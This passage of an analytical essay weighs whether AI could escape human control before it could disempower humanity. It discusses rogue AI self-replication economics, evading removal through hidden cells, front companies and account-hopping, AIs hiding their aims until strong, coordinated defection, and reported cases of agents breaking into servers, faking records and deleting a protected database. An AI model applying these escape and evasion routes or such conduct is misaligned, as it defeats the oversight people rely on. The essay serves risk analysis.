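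Other forecasters have reached large numbers by different methods. *Counting AGIs* describes how Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI progress, divided the compute used to train GPT-4 by the length of its training run and estimated that the training hardware could produce about 3 million tokens a second. At ten tokens a second per human equivalent, that is enough to run 300,000 copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

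All these totals count copies running on hardware that AI companies own and can switch off. A population that has escaped their control will probably be far smaller. Karnofsky's headquarters is meant to close that gap, but it is the least certain step in his argument because the AIs have to secure the property before anyone realises what it is for.

His assumption that AIs will coordinate is just as important. One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI and will balance one another, but he replied that this doesn't help if the AIs are on the same side. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* makes a similar argument about a unified AI that cares nothing for human welfare, but treats the outcome as hard to predict if the AI is not unified or not completely indifferent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves without permission,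 but nearly all were copies of one model. It is a much bigger step for rival companies' models, doing different jobs for different owners, to join a revolt.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

Vermeer, who wrote the RAND study of ways to fight a rogue AI, also led a RAND project on whether AI could kill everyone. His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. He explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they did not ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone and ignored any outcome short of extinction, including the collapse of society.

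They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate warming of the climate. Nuclear weapons seemed insufficient. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions could not reach everybody, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland.

Disease was more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. But some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find and kill them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion about this scenario: "we cannot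 rule out the possibility".

The clearest physical threat was industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the plastic the world makes each year, could make all of Earth uninhabitable for people. The RAND team called this a true extinction threat, although they could not say how AI would help cause it. The AI would have to produce the gases on that scale without inspectors noticing or understanding the purpose.

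In all three scenarios, the team concluded, an AI would need

- the goal of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and did not discover the plan in time;
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

An AI that lacked any one of these would fail. Vermeer thought it plausible that somebody might create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, but he thought using them to kill everyone would be immensely difficult. He favoured AI safety research and opposed halting AI development, because he thought its benefits were too valuable to give up for such an uncertain danger.

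*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three methods. This is a fair criticism of any general reassurance drawn from the study, because failing to find a workable plan using three methods does not show that no other method would work, especially if the AI is cleverer than the researchers. The objection weakens the four requirements less, since almost any method of killing everyone would require the AI to act on the physical world and keep running after the people who maintain the machines are dead.

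Extinction is also a higher bar than disempowerment. Any AI able to kill everyone could end humanity's control over its future, but an AI could end that control without being able to kill everyone. An AI that ruled over living people would not need the goal of extinction, and it would not have to reach every remote island community. It could make people run the power stations, so it would not need to be able to maintain itself as long as they obeyed. RAND's finding that extinction would be very hard is therefore little evidence about how hard it would be to take control. Ruling does carry a risk that extinction would remove, because the people still alive might keep looking for a way to get rid of the AI.

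### What persistence does not supply

The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says they would need to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. An AI that is good enough at hiding, evading oversight and resisting shutdown is uncontainable, but it could still lack physical reach, a secure supply of chips and electricity, and an advantage over defenders who have AI of their own.

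**Physical reach.** An AI confined to computers can steal money and switch things off, but to rule, it must be able to stop people from pulling out cables and make them act against their will. Robots are not yet much help with this. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes the failure rate in its title from Stanford University's annual AI Index. Software may improve robots faster than new hardware could. Anthropic tested language models as supervisors of separate programs that turn camera images into movements of a robot arm. Supervision still made results slightly worse on tasks the arm's program could manage alone, but the strongest models helped on tasks it could not.

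If robots become common before anyone secures them, an AI might not need to build its own. RAND has warned that millions of them could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Another RAND exercise imagined an AI that controlled robots and drones as well as water and power supplies. Until robots are common, an AI's most capable physical helpers would be people, whom it could hire, deceive or threaten. Their help might be enough for sabotage or for setting up a hidden data centre. Governing a hostile population would require many more helpers, any of whom could reveal what the AI was doing.

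**Chips and power.** Copies of an AI that run on rented or stolen machines depend on chips and power from an economy that people run. They can keep running for years without controlling any of that economy, as long as nobody cuts them off. To disempower humanity, an AI would have to make sure that nobody could cut it off.

The most complete solution would be a self-sufficient AI population, which Cotra described in January 2026 as AIs that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human died. They would have to repair power lines and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon, etch the silicon into chips and build new data centres to hold them. She thought such a population was more likely than not within ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years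 and gave a median estimate of 50 years.

Their disagreement is mostly about the physical world. Cotra thinks robots are held back mainly by poor brains, which AI progress is improving. Lee points to robots' hands, repair costs and knowledge that nobody has written down. He suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

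Cotra also thinks AI could plausibly take over and stay in control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. That would depend on how many people it needed. She guesses that tens of millions now keep the world's AI running. If it needed only a few thousand, coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough. Lee can imagine a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks this would take far more than a thousand people, probably tens of millions, and he hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

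**Superiority over defenders.** Rogue AIs would also have to beat people who can use AI to find them, repair security holes and design vaccines. Computing power is a rough measure of each side's strength. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The median estimates in Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put Google DeepMind slightly behind OpenAI, and Anthropic at about two thirds of OpenAI's total. Even if every copy of one company's model turned against humanity and kept all of that company's machines, others would still control most of the world's computing power.

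To overcome that disadvantage, the rogue AIs would need to be much more capable than the defenders' systems, or those systems would have to fail or change sides. The defenders could also lose their advantage if people came to depend on AI for their own defence. Cotra describes a stage well beyond self-sufficiency, at which people contribute nothing useful to any physical task and every country relies on a fully automated military. The AIs could then trivially take over if they wanted to.

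### Three hard cases

Suppose that a single superintelligent AI is hiding on a few computers, with no territory and nobody under its command. At the speed forecast in AI 2027, it would do 50 years of human thinking in a year, while one company's fleet of AIs already does the work of millions of people. It could not win by thinking more, so it would have to find plans that no number of weaker minds would find or block. The definition covers what an AI could do from where it starts, including any growth it could achieve against resistance. If this AI could reliably go from a few computers to controlling the world, it would therefore be capable of disempowering humanity on the day it escaped, even though it would look harmless. Nobody knows whether any degree of intelligence would make that possible. Its chances would be better in a world full of badly secured robots and data centres.

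A million copies of average human ability could not disempower humanity, even if they cooperated perfectly, unless they multiplied several hundredfold or became much more capable. They would be fewer than the 2.1 million people who work for the world's largest employer, and less than a three-hundredth of Karnofsky's population. They would need the equivalent of roughly 200,000 to 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips, depending on whether we use Epoch's or Karnofsky's figure for the computing power each copy needs. That is 1 to 2% of the world total, which Epoch AI put at around 20 million, and about 30 to 60% of the capacity of the largest known AI data centre. The copies could run an enormous fraud operation, but they would have trouble hiding their electricity use, and average ability would give them no obvious way to overcome experts with AI systems of their own.

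The last AI can release a devastating pandemic but can't maintain a power grid afterwards. Such a pandemic could kill billions of people, and the RAND team expected that the infrastructure the AI runs on would then almost certainly shut down. No AI would be in charge afterwards, so this unprecedented harm would fall short of disempowerment if the survivors could rebuild. They might not manage to, since the RAND team also warned that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

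The same AI might do better by threatening a pandemic than by causing one. People would stay alive to run the grid, and governments might give it money or leave its servers alone. But carrying out the threat would also destroy the AI, so the more it demanded, the less believable the threat would be. Nuclear-armed states have found that their weapons are good for deterring an invasion but much less useful for making other countries obey. To rule by threat, the AI would have to keep the threat credible for decades while people worked on vaccines and searched for its stockpile. If it couldn't, it could still cause a catastrophe and nobody would dare to attack it, but it would not be able to govern.

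## Which capability would come first

An AI can be hard to remove or powerful without being both. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Limited | Capable of disempowering humanity |
|---|---|---|
| **Containable** | The agents that broke into Hugging Face, which stopped when OpenAI stopped the model | A company's AI that could defeat the rest of the world if it got loose, but still runs in one guarded data centre |
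| **Uncontainable** | Copies of a modest model that live on fraud, on hidden machines in dozens of countries | An AI spread around the world, with its own electricity and chips and a lasting advantage over defenders |

An AI could be uncontainable without being capable of disempowering humanity. For example, copies of an AI that fund themselves through fraud might survive every police attempt to shut them down and still have no way to govern anybody.

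An AI could also be capable of disempowering humanity before it became uncontainable, because it can have an ability before it gets the chance to use it. The AI in the guarded data centre counts as capable because of what it could do once it escaped. Until then it isn't rogue, and its operators could still delete it. It would become uncontainable only after it escaped or gained enough power from inside the data centre. This order is less obvious because people who couldn't stop an AI from ruling them presumably couldn't switch it off either.

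The two capabilities could first appear in different AIs. The first uncontainable AI might be a small open-weight model that anyone can download, while the first AI capable of disempowering humanity would more likely be some company's best model.

The definitions also favour uncontainable AI coming first. An AI is uncontainable if people can't contain it with the effort they are willing to make, but it is capable of disempowering humanity only if it could overcome their best resistance. Carelessness can therefore bring forward the first uncontainable AI, but not the first AI capable of disempowering humanity.

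### The argument for a near-tie

The argument that the two capabilities would arrive almost together comes from Kokotajlo's 2020 question about warning shots. He imagined an AI about as capable as a very clever politician that escapes, tries to take over the world and gets no further than North Korea before people stop it. He thought this implausible because very little ability separates an AI too weak to do frightening damage from one too strong to fail. An AI between the two would probably realise that it could still fail, and wait.

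This becomes an argument about which capability comes first only with some added premises:

1. The range of ability between frightening people and being sure of taking over is narrow.
2. An AI that people cannot remove is already within that range.
3. AI progress crosses the range quickly.
4. An AI within the range waits, so people see nothing until it is too late.

A commenter asked Kokotajlo whether the range is narrow for humans. It is if the lower end means taking over a country, but not if it means killing many people or scaring everyone who hears about it, since terrorists have done both without coming close to ruling the world. The commenter expected AI employees to embezzle money, AI assistants to threaten their users and AI soldiers to desert, all well before any AI could take over.

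The premise that an unremovable AI must already be frightening seems even weaker. Copies of an AI that pay for their computing with petty fraud might be impossible to eradicate but too minor to make the news. They would fall below Kokotajlo's range, so the gap between the two capabilities could be wide even if his range were narrow.

The speed of progress is harder to dismiss, because the time between the two capabilities is the difference in ability divided by the rate at which AI improves. Suppose the difference would take 24 months to cover at the current rate, as in the earlier illustration. If AI systems took over AI research and made progress six times as fast, the same difference would take four months.

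An AI that decided to wait would hide the gap between the two capabilities, but wouldn't shorten it. If an AI became able to win a war against humanity three years after it became able to survive removal, the gap would be three years even if nobody knew when it gained the first capability.

Not every AI would wait. Kokotajlo suggested that an AI with little to gain from patience might try to escape and conquer the world with only a 1% chance of success, and he gave a scenario like this about a 5% probability. Companies retrain and replace their models often, so a model that expected to lose its goals in the next update might act before then. An AI that cared only about the next hour would have no reason to wait. Others might misjudge their own strength, or fail to understand that unplugging a particular machine would switch them off.

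### Would similar AI systems all defect at once?

In a forum debate in December 2020, one researcher argued that the world's advanced AI systems would probably be very alike. Training a model costs far more than running it, so most organisations would use copies of the first advanced model instead of training their own. Rivals would imitate a method that had already worked. Developers would also use each generation of AI to help build the next, which could pass goals from one generation to another. Most AI systems would then be aligned, or misaligned, to about the same degree. If they were misaligned and hiding it, they could easily coordinate, wait for the best moment and turn against people at the same time, leaving people no chance to recover.

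A critic disputed several of these steps. Companies might start from the same algorithms but train their systems further for different jobs, which could change how well aligned each system was. Humans are very similar to one another and still fail to cooperate, and even identical copies of an AI might each have selfish goals. The critic also thought the argument depended on a sudden jump in AI systems' collective abilities, from barely deceiving anyone to carrying out a flawless joint betrayal, with no clumsy attempts in between.

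Another participant replied that this required no jump. Taking over, deceiving people and judging whether a takeover would succeed are separate abilities. All three could improve smoothly, and if deception and judgement matured first, the first takeover attempt would succeed. Mutinous sailors keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side, so a captain may get no warning even though support for the mutiny grew gradually.

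The critic accepted that people might never see a failed takeover before a successful one, but thought this mattered little because AI systems would misbehave in smaller ways first. Assuming smooth progress, and that nobody had solved the problem by the time AI systems were capable enough to do the damage, the critic gave these probabilities for what people would see:

- 95% for AI misconduct that did minor damage, such as an assistant lying about which scheduling tools it can use;
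- 90% for misconduct comparable to a crime, such as embezzlement;
- 60% for a major incident, such as an AI secretly blowing up an enemy's building;
- 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world.

The mutiny comparison shows that smooth progress in AI doesn't guarantee a failed takeover attempt as a warning. It also shows why the ability to escape could come much earlier than the ability to take over. A sailor who only wants to desert needs one night in port, and could be gone months before the mutineers are ready. For there to be no warning, the AI systems willing to wait would have to stop all the others from escaping.

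If AI systems defected together from inside companies, they would not need to escape, because they would already have the companies' computers. But one company's AI would still be outmatched in computing power, so rival companies' models would have to join in. Even copies of a single model may not act together. Hundreds of the agents that exchanged messages in the July 2026 incident took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. However, those agents were trying to pass a test, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how copies with a shared long-term goal would act.

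### The argument that uncontainability comes well before

A rogue AI survives if responders miss a single copy, but to rule it has to win everywhere that people might organise against it. This suggests that AI would become uncontainable before it could disempower humanity, provided that survival takes fairly ordinary skills, those skills aren't also enough to rule, and developers don't reach both capabilities at once.

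METR introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023 for the abilities an agent needs to acquire and manage resources, evade shutdown and adapt to new challenges. These abilities seem fairly ordinary. If a copy ran on a processor that costs $1 an hour to rent, it would need to earn $24 a day, which a competent freelance programmer or a mediocre scammer could do. It would also need to set up servers and move to new ones when it lost access to the old ones, which is routine work for a system administrator. METR (2024) judged that shutting down rogue agents would be impractical once they had hidden in many separate computer clusters.

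Defenders would have a better chance of stopping an AI from paying for computing power than of stopping the crimes that fund it. Nobody can prevent all online fraud, but cloud companies could check who rents their most powerful processors. A large population of AI copies would also be easier to notice than a small one. Defenders would therefore probably have more success keeping the population small than eliminating it, and a small population is enough for the AI to survive.

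An even easier but less durable way to escape is for an agent to leave its weights behind and copy only the text files that hold its instructions and memories. It could then open an account with an AI company and run on that company's model. This takes very little skill, but the company could stop the agent by closing the account, so the agent would have to keep finding new accounts or switch to an open-weight model that it could run itself.

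None of this gives an AI the physical reach, secure supply of chips and electricity, or advantage over defenders that it would need to rule. Getting some of these involves building factories, which takes time even with excellent planning, whereas a hidden copy can survive as long as a complete search isn't worth the effort.

The size of the lead depends on how hard people try to remove the AI. An AI might survive one company's response years before any AI could take over. Surviving an all-out effort by every major state is much harder. If those states were willing to shut down networks and search data centres one by one, the AI might need its own electricity or the protection of a powerful government, either of which would give it some of what it needed to rule. Better security for model weights and stricter checks on cloud customers would also delay uncontainable AI, perhaps without delaying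 the most capable AI.

### Disempowerment with no escape

An AI might disempower humanity without leaving the computers where its owners put it. The argument for this has three premises. The first is that companies and governments will hand more and more decisions to AI because those that refuse will fall behind. The second is that what these systems do will drift away from what people want, either because the AIs are misaligned or because of the combined effects of their work. The third is that by the time people want to reverse this, they will no longer be able to.

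Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues that subverted institutions are a greater danger than fugitive copies, at least for AI of about human ability or slightly above. He expects fugitives to fall behind, and points out that while they struggle to survive, people will be deliberately deploying millions of other AI systems, any of which might be misaligned. Some will do very sensitive work, including research to build better AI. A misaligned AI working inside a research laboratory can do things that a fugitive can't, and might shape its own successors. It might not need to be superintelligent. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* focuses on AI of roughly human level, well beyond the models that existed when it was written.

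Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, described two versions of this future in *What failure looks like* (2019). In one, which he called "going out with a whimper", AI becomes extremely good at pursuing whatever people can measure. Police forces lower the number of reported crimes by suppressing complaints, and investors grow richer on paper while advisers manipulate them into believing they have influence. People sense that something is wrong, but they may never all agree that things have gone wrong. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

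In the other version, "going out with a bang", training produces some AI systems that seek influence. They make themselves useful for as long as that is the best way to gain influence. Some small failures occur, such as an automated company taking its customers' money and disappearing. Then a war or a serious cyberattack sets off a chain of failures from which people can't recover, because the influence-seeking systems no longer gain anything by behaving well. Christiano also imagined a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order that nobody obeys, and their attempts to respond fail in the same way.

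Delegation could become irreversible well before such a crisis. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared AI systems to employees and imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion of them. In that world, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the system as a whole could clearly stop anyone who tried to undo the delegation.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without any AI seeking power. Today's economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need humans. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. If AI did all this work, that need would disappear. The paper compares such states to those funded by oil, which can ignore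 their citizens more easily than states that depend on taxing them.

The obvious remedies could make matters worse. A government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then rely on a state that no longer needed them. AI-run policing might also let that state predict and suppress protest. In the mildest version of disempowerment, people stay rich while their share of decisions falls towards zero. In the worst, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

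In this scenario, every AI might follow its instructions correctly, so there would be no rogue AI to contain, but humanity would still lose the ability to decide its future. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that humans can lose control even if AI doesn't gain it. Society could also become so dependent on AI that it can't collectively decide to switch it off, a deadlock that Gruetzemacher lists as one kind of accidental loss of control.

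Such accounts may underestimate resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but omit the feedback that would slow them down, so societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička instead expects people to reinterpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth worldwide decline, but the conflict might still end badly, since the countries that resisted most might also fall behind.

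People might also resist badly. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that humanity's response to artificial superintelligence (ASI) could be extremely incompetent. In one of its examples, a programming error at OpenAI reversed a model's training signal, so the model learned to produce the most sexually explicit text it could. The team was asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

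Uncontainable AI could come first even if AI disempowered humanity through its institutions. An AI able to run a ministry or a research laboratory could very probably run a hidden server too, so the ability to survive on its own might have existed for years without any AI using it. Disempowerment could come first if companies guarded their weights well, open-weight models stayed too weak to survive on their own, and governments meanwhile gave AI control of their armies and economies. In Christiano's "bang", the two would arrive together, as people lost control of their institutions and faced AI systems too sophisticated to remove.

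Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI has enough access to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. Misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could be the trigger, so solving alignment would not entirely remove the danger. They advise limiting what AI systems are permitted to do, which would help even if an AI never tried to escape.

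### What AI behaviour in 2025 and 2026 suggests

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* found that AI companies' own agents could not yet make a rogue deployment highly robust. AI could not yet disempower humanity either, so the evidence about which capability would come first is indirect.

The unevenness of AI abilities is a reason to expect uncontainable AI first. By 2026 models could break into weakly defended servers and copy themselves there, while robots still failed at most household tasks and the best models fell short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee. Companies also train AI heavily on programming and computer security, which are among the skills an escaped AI would need most. But uneven abilities could also produce an AI that is excellent at research or persuasion and bad at hiding, which would make it more dangerous inside an institution than outside one.

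The clumsy misconduct of AI agents in these years counts against the idea that an AI would show no warning signs until it was ready to take over. Agents faked records and broke into another company to cheat on a test, and one deleted a database it had been told to leave alone. But none of them was attempting a takeover, so these cases can't show how an AI with that aim would behave. People also notice and correct the clumsy cases, which could eventually leave only the AIs that are patient. Christiano warned that if people were good at stopping small failures early, they might never see a medium-sized one.

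To wait in this way, an AI would need to know that it was too weak to win and hide what it wanted until it was stronger. It is uncertain whether current models could do this. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded the quality of 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. It rated strategic deception "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence for it exists but has significant flaws. It rated situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". But that rating changed with how strictly the studies were scored, partly because tests cannot reliably distinguish self-knowledge from memorised facts.

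A review of 19 studies called autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it found on the subject pointed in opposite directions. The review covered models only up to mid-2025. The chain of copies that Palisade Research reported in 2026 is much stronger evidence that an AI can copy itself, though not that the copies could survive a search for them. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. Realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities might themselves be too dangerous to run. For example, nobody can responsibly release an AI onto the internet to find out whether it can be removed.

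The evidence therefore makes it likely that some AI will be able to survive one company's response before any AI can defeat humanity. There is much less evidence about survival against determined states, and almost none about how many months or years would separate the two capabilities. The length of that gap depends heavily on how much AI speeds up its own development, which is also the work Ngo would least like a misaligned AI to do.

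## Whether a surviving rogue population would grow strong enough to take over

If AI becomes able to survive removal before any AI can take over, the surviving copies might still take over later. To do so, they would have to multiply, improve, or gain control of other AI systems while people tried to stop them and AI companies kept building stronger models.

### The 2024 exchange on autonomous replication

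Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that such growth was likely. Segerie pointed out that an AI able to earn more than the roughly $1 an hour its processor costs could use the surplus to start another copy, which could do the same.

Segerie expected the number of copies to level off, and worried more about how the copies would change. Those that were better at surviving and gaining resources would leave more descendants, so the population would become more capable and more inclined to preserve itself. Some copies might play dead to avoid removal, as happened in one simulation of evolution. Selection would also act on the copies' goals, and Segerie thought it would eventually push them towards a full takeover.

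An early AI that could copy itself but adapted badly might be easy to stop. If an AI could also hide successfully and resist shutdown, Segerie gave a 60% probability that its release would start an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control. The first such AIs would not necessarily kill everyone, but Segerie found the next generation terrifying.

Richard Ngo, who considers subverted institutions the greater danger, replied that fugitive AIs would live on the fringes of society and spend much of their effort avoiding removal. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories with far less compute. If they grew enough to spend millions of dollars on computing, they would in effect be large criminal organisations, which police have many ways to find. He thought superintelligent AI, however, could overcome these obstacles.

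He compared rogue AIs to North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the United States and China were racing to build something far more destructive than nuclear weapons. North Korea might cause trouble, but it would fall further behind each year. If the two powers found the will to end their race, they could easily deal with North Korea too.

Several people disagreed with parts of this. One pointed out that Ngo's comparison depends on the leading companies continuing to advance. If misalignment looked serious, people might want those companies to slow down, while the rogue AIs would carry on. Governments couldn't track a project run by rogue AIs through its human employees, as they can with an ordinary AI project, because it wouldn't need any. It would also have plenty of skilled labour, which is usually scarce. This participant guessed that a serious attempt to slow down AI development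 would be about 20% less likely to work if capable AIs were at large.

Ngo answered that a world able to pause AI companies could also easily throttle rogue AIs. The participant agreed that this would reduce the risk, but thought cutting off the rogue AIs completely might be considerably harder than slowing the companies down.

Others questioned whether rogue AIs would need to match the laboratories' research, since AIs that were good at hacking could steal the results. They might also have more compute than the laboratories if they could break into most of the computers on the internet.

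Another participant made a narrower claim, that rogue AIs of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down completely even if the world tried, because they could split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells and use front companies to buy processors. The participant did not claim that these AIs could get even 5% of the world's processors, and expected their position to worsen as people handled new chips more carefully. A reader can therefore accept much of Segerie's case for survival and still agree with Ngo about growth.

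### New copies minus removed copies

A simple model shows why survival and growth can come apart. Let N be the number of working copies, b the number of new copies that each existing copy starts per week, and r the fraction of copies that people remove per week. Then

weekly change in N = (b − r) × N

A small population survives if b is greater than r. If people remove a tenth of the copies each week, a typical copy lasts ten weeks, and it has to start more than one new copy in that time.

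If b and r never changed, the population would grow exponentially for ever. In practice both income and detection would limit it. The copies would compete for the same customers and fraud victims, so there is some largest amount Y that they could earn between them in a week. If each copy costs c a week to run, they can pay for at most Y/c copies. A larger population also leaves more traces and gives people more reason to search. Suppose the removal rate starts at r₀ and rises by d for each extra copy. Growth then stops when removals catch up with new copies, so the ceiling is

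maximum N = the smaller of Y/c and (b − r₀)/d

As an invented example, suppose the copies can earn $10 million a week and each costs $1 an hour, or $168 a week, to run. Their income would support about 60,000 copies. Suppose also that each copy starts a new one every two weeks, and that people detect and remove 20% of a small population each week, plus three percentage points more for every additional 10,000 copies. Removals would match new copies at a population of 100,000, so income is the tighter limit. If the copies doubled their income, they could afford about 119,000, but detection would still stop growth at 100,000. To grow beyond that, they would have to get better at both earning and hiding.

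In the sceptical essay *AI Replication*, Rohlf (2024) thought rogue AIs could earn enough from honest online work, such as programming, writing and finding security flaws, to pay for running an AI and perhaps for adjusting its model, but not for training new ones. Cybercrime pays much better. Rohlf put the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million and cited estimates that North Korea stole $600 million to $1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022. But crime on that scale attracts police and security researchers.

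Even North Korea's income would not buy a large share of the world's AI compute. At $1 an hour, $1 billion rents about 114,000 processors for a year. If these were all Nvidia H100s, they would make up about 0.6% of Epoch AI's estimated world total of around 20 million.

Stolen computing is free, but few computers can run a large model, and scattered processors work less efficiently than those in a data centre. One participant in the 2024 exchange made a rough estimate for a ten-trillion-parameter model split across 20 machines, each with eight processors, linked by fast internet connections. The machines would reach only about 20 to 25% of their full speed because they would spend so much time waiting for data.

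### Growing while falling behind

A rogue population would probably need a rising share of the world's AI compute to overcome defenders who have their own AI, and that is harder to achieve than rising numbers. If the population's compute grows by a factor of g each year and the world's grows by a factor of G, its share is multiplied by g/G each year, so the share rises only if g is greater than G.

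Suppose a rogue population holds 0.1% of the world's AI compute and the world total triples every year. After two years, the total is nine times as large.

| Yearly growth in the rogue population's compute | Share after two years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.011% |
| 3-fold | 0.1% |
| 10-fold | 1.1% |
| 30-fold | 10% |

If a rogue population stays the same size, its share falls to a ninth of what it was. To reach 10%, it has to grow 900-fold in two years, or 30-fold a year, which means doubling about every ten and a half weeks. Software can copy itself much faster than that, but the copies need computers to run on.

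If the world total is 20 million H100s, 0.1% is 20,000, which would cost about $175 million a year at $1 an hour each. Two years later, 10% would be the equivalent of 18 million H100s, which would cost $158 billion a year at the same price, or more than $50 billion if the price of computing had fallen by two thirds. Stealing that much every year would probably provoke a determined response. Even with 10%, the rogue AIs would have only about the same share of the world's computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

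The result changes if world compute stops growing. If the rogue population still tripled its own compute each year, its share would go from 0.1% to 10% in a little over four years. Ngo's critic had this situation in mind. Whether the population could keep tripling its compute depends on where it gets its processors. If a pause came with strict controls on the sale and rental of chips, as Ngo expected, g would fall along with G, but if it covered only the big companies' training runs, the rogue AIs could keep renting computers.

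### A minimum size as well as a maximum

Some populations might fail to grow from a single copy but grow once they are large. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models agents that break into computers to start more agents. If the agents work separately, growth depends only on how capable each one is, as in the simple model above. But if they work together, a larger group has a better chance of breaking in, because its members can search for different weaknesses and share what they find. Ecologists call this kind of benefit an Allee effect.

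In the model, a group of N agents succeeds with probability

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the success rate of a tested group of N₀ agents and β measures how much the agents gain from working together. In one of the paper's examples, a company tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10%, when new copies would need a rate of 20% to keep pace with losses. The company might conclude that this model could never sustain a rogue population. The benefit of teamwork in the example is tiny, since doubling the group removes only about 2.4% of the remaining chance of failure. Even so, any group larger than about 463 agents would grow.

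Nobody knows whether real agents are close to such a threshold. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but Crawley and Tanaka note that its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16. Their model predicts unlimited growth above the threshold because it leaves out scarcity and assumes that large populations are no easier to detect than small ones. If income were limited and large populations were easier to detect, a population above the threshold would grow only until it reached the ceiling.

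If the copies had to work together to survive, responders would not need to find every one, because a population below some minimum size would die out. They would need to find every copy of the AI that Segerie described, since any one of them could support itself and restart the population.

### What selection would favour

Ngo thought the evolutionary part of Segerie's argument was weak because evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design. Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose one copy in a million has a change that makes its descendants multiply 10% faster each week than the rest. Those descendants would need about 145 weeks, or nearly three years, to become as numerous as all the others. In that time, AI companies would release several generations of models.

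But rogue AIs could improve deliberately as well as by chance. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a mathematical comparison of different kinds of evolution, found that natural selection can be extremely slow when the better-adapted lineage starts out rare. Adaptation is faster if descendants inherit what their parents have learned, and faster still if the AI designs and selects new variants, provided it learns effectively enough. A simple way for an agent to pass on what it has learned is to write down a trick that worked and give the note to its copies.

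Segerie replied to Ngo that the original post had given the wrong impression, and that rogue AIs would not improve through blind evolution alone. Open-source programmers would also find ways to shrink models and run them on scattered, cheaper hardware, because useful agents are worth a lot of money. Rogue copies could use these improvements without having to invent them.

How much the copies could improve depends on what they can change. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) discusses agents that copy only their text files and rely on someone else's model. Changing the text creates a new variant, and selection among variants could make such agents better at surviving and spreading, but only within the limits of the underlying model. An AI that has its own weights can also train them further, but large gains from training usually take a lot of compute, which escaped copies lack.

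It also does not follow that AIs able to preserve themselves would become able to take over. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing each one gets. Without further assumptions, the AIs in this model do not necessarily get better at winning resources over time. Which traits evolve depends on how AIs obtain computing. For example, if deceiving human evaluators gets an AI extra computing in addition to what its real ability earns, evolution selects for both ability and deception.

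Copies in a rogue population would get computing power by earning money or breaking into computers, and keep it by avoiding removal. Selection might therefore favour copies that were small, cheap to run and unlikely to attract attention. A copy that spent half its income on preparing to conquer the world would be at a disadvantage against copies that spent everything on multiplying. Selection for survival does not generally produce a desire to rule, and it has not done so in rats, for example. But seeking power would become an advantage if power were the best protection, for instance because defenders were finding copies wherever they hid.

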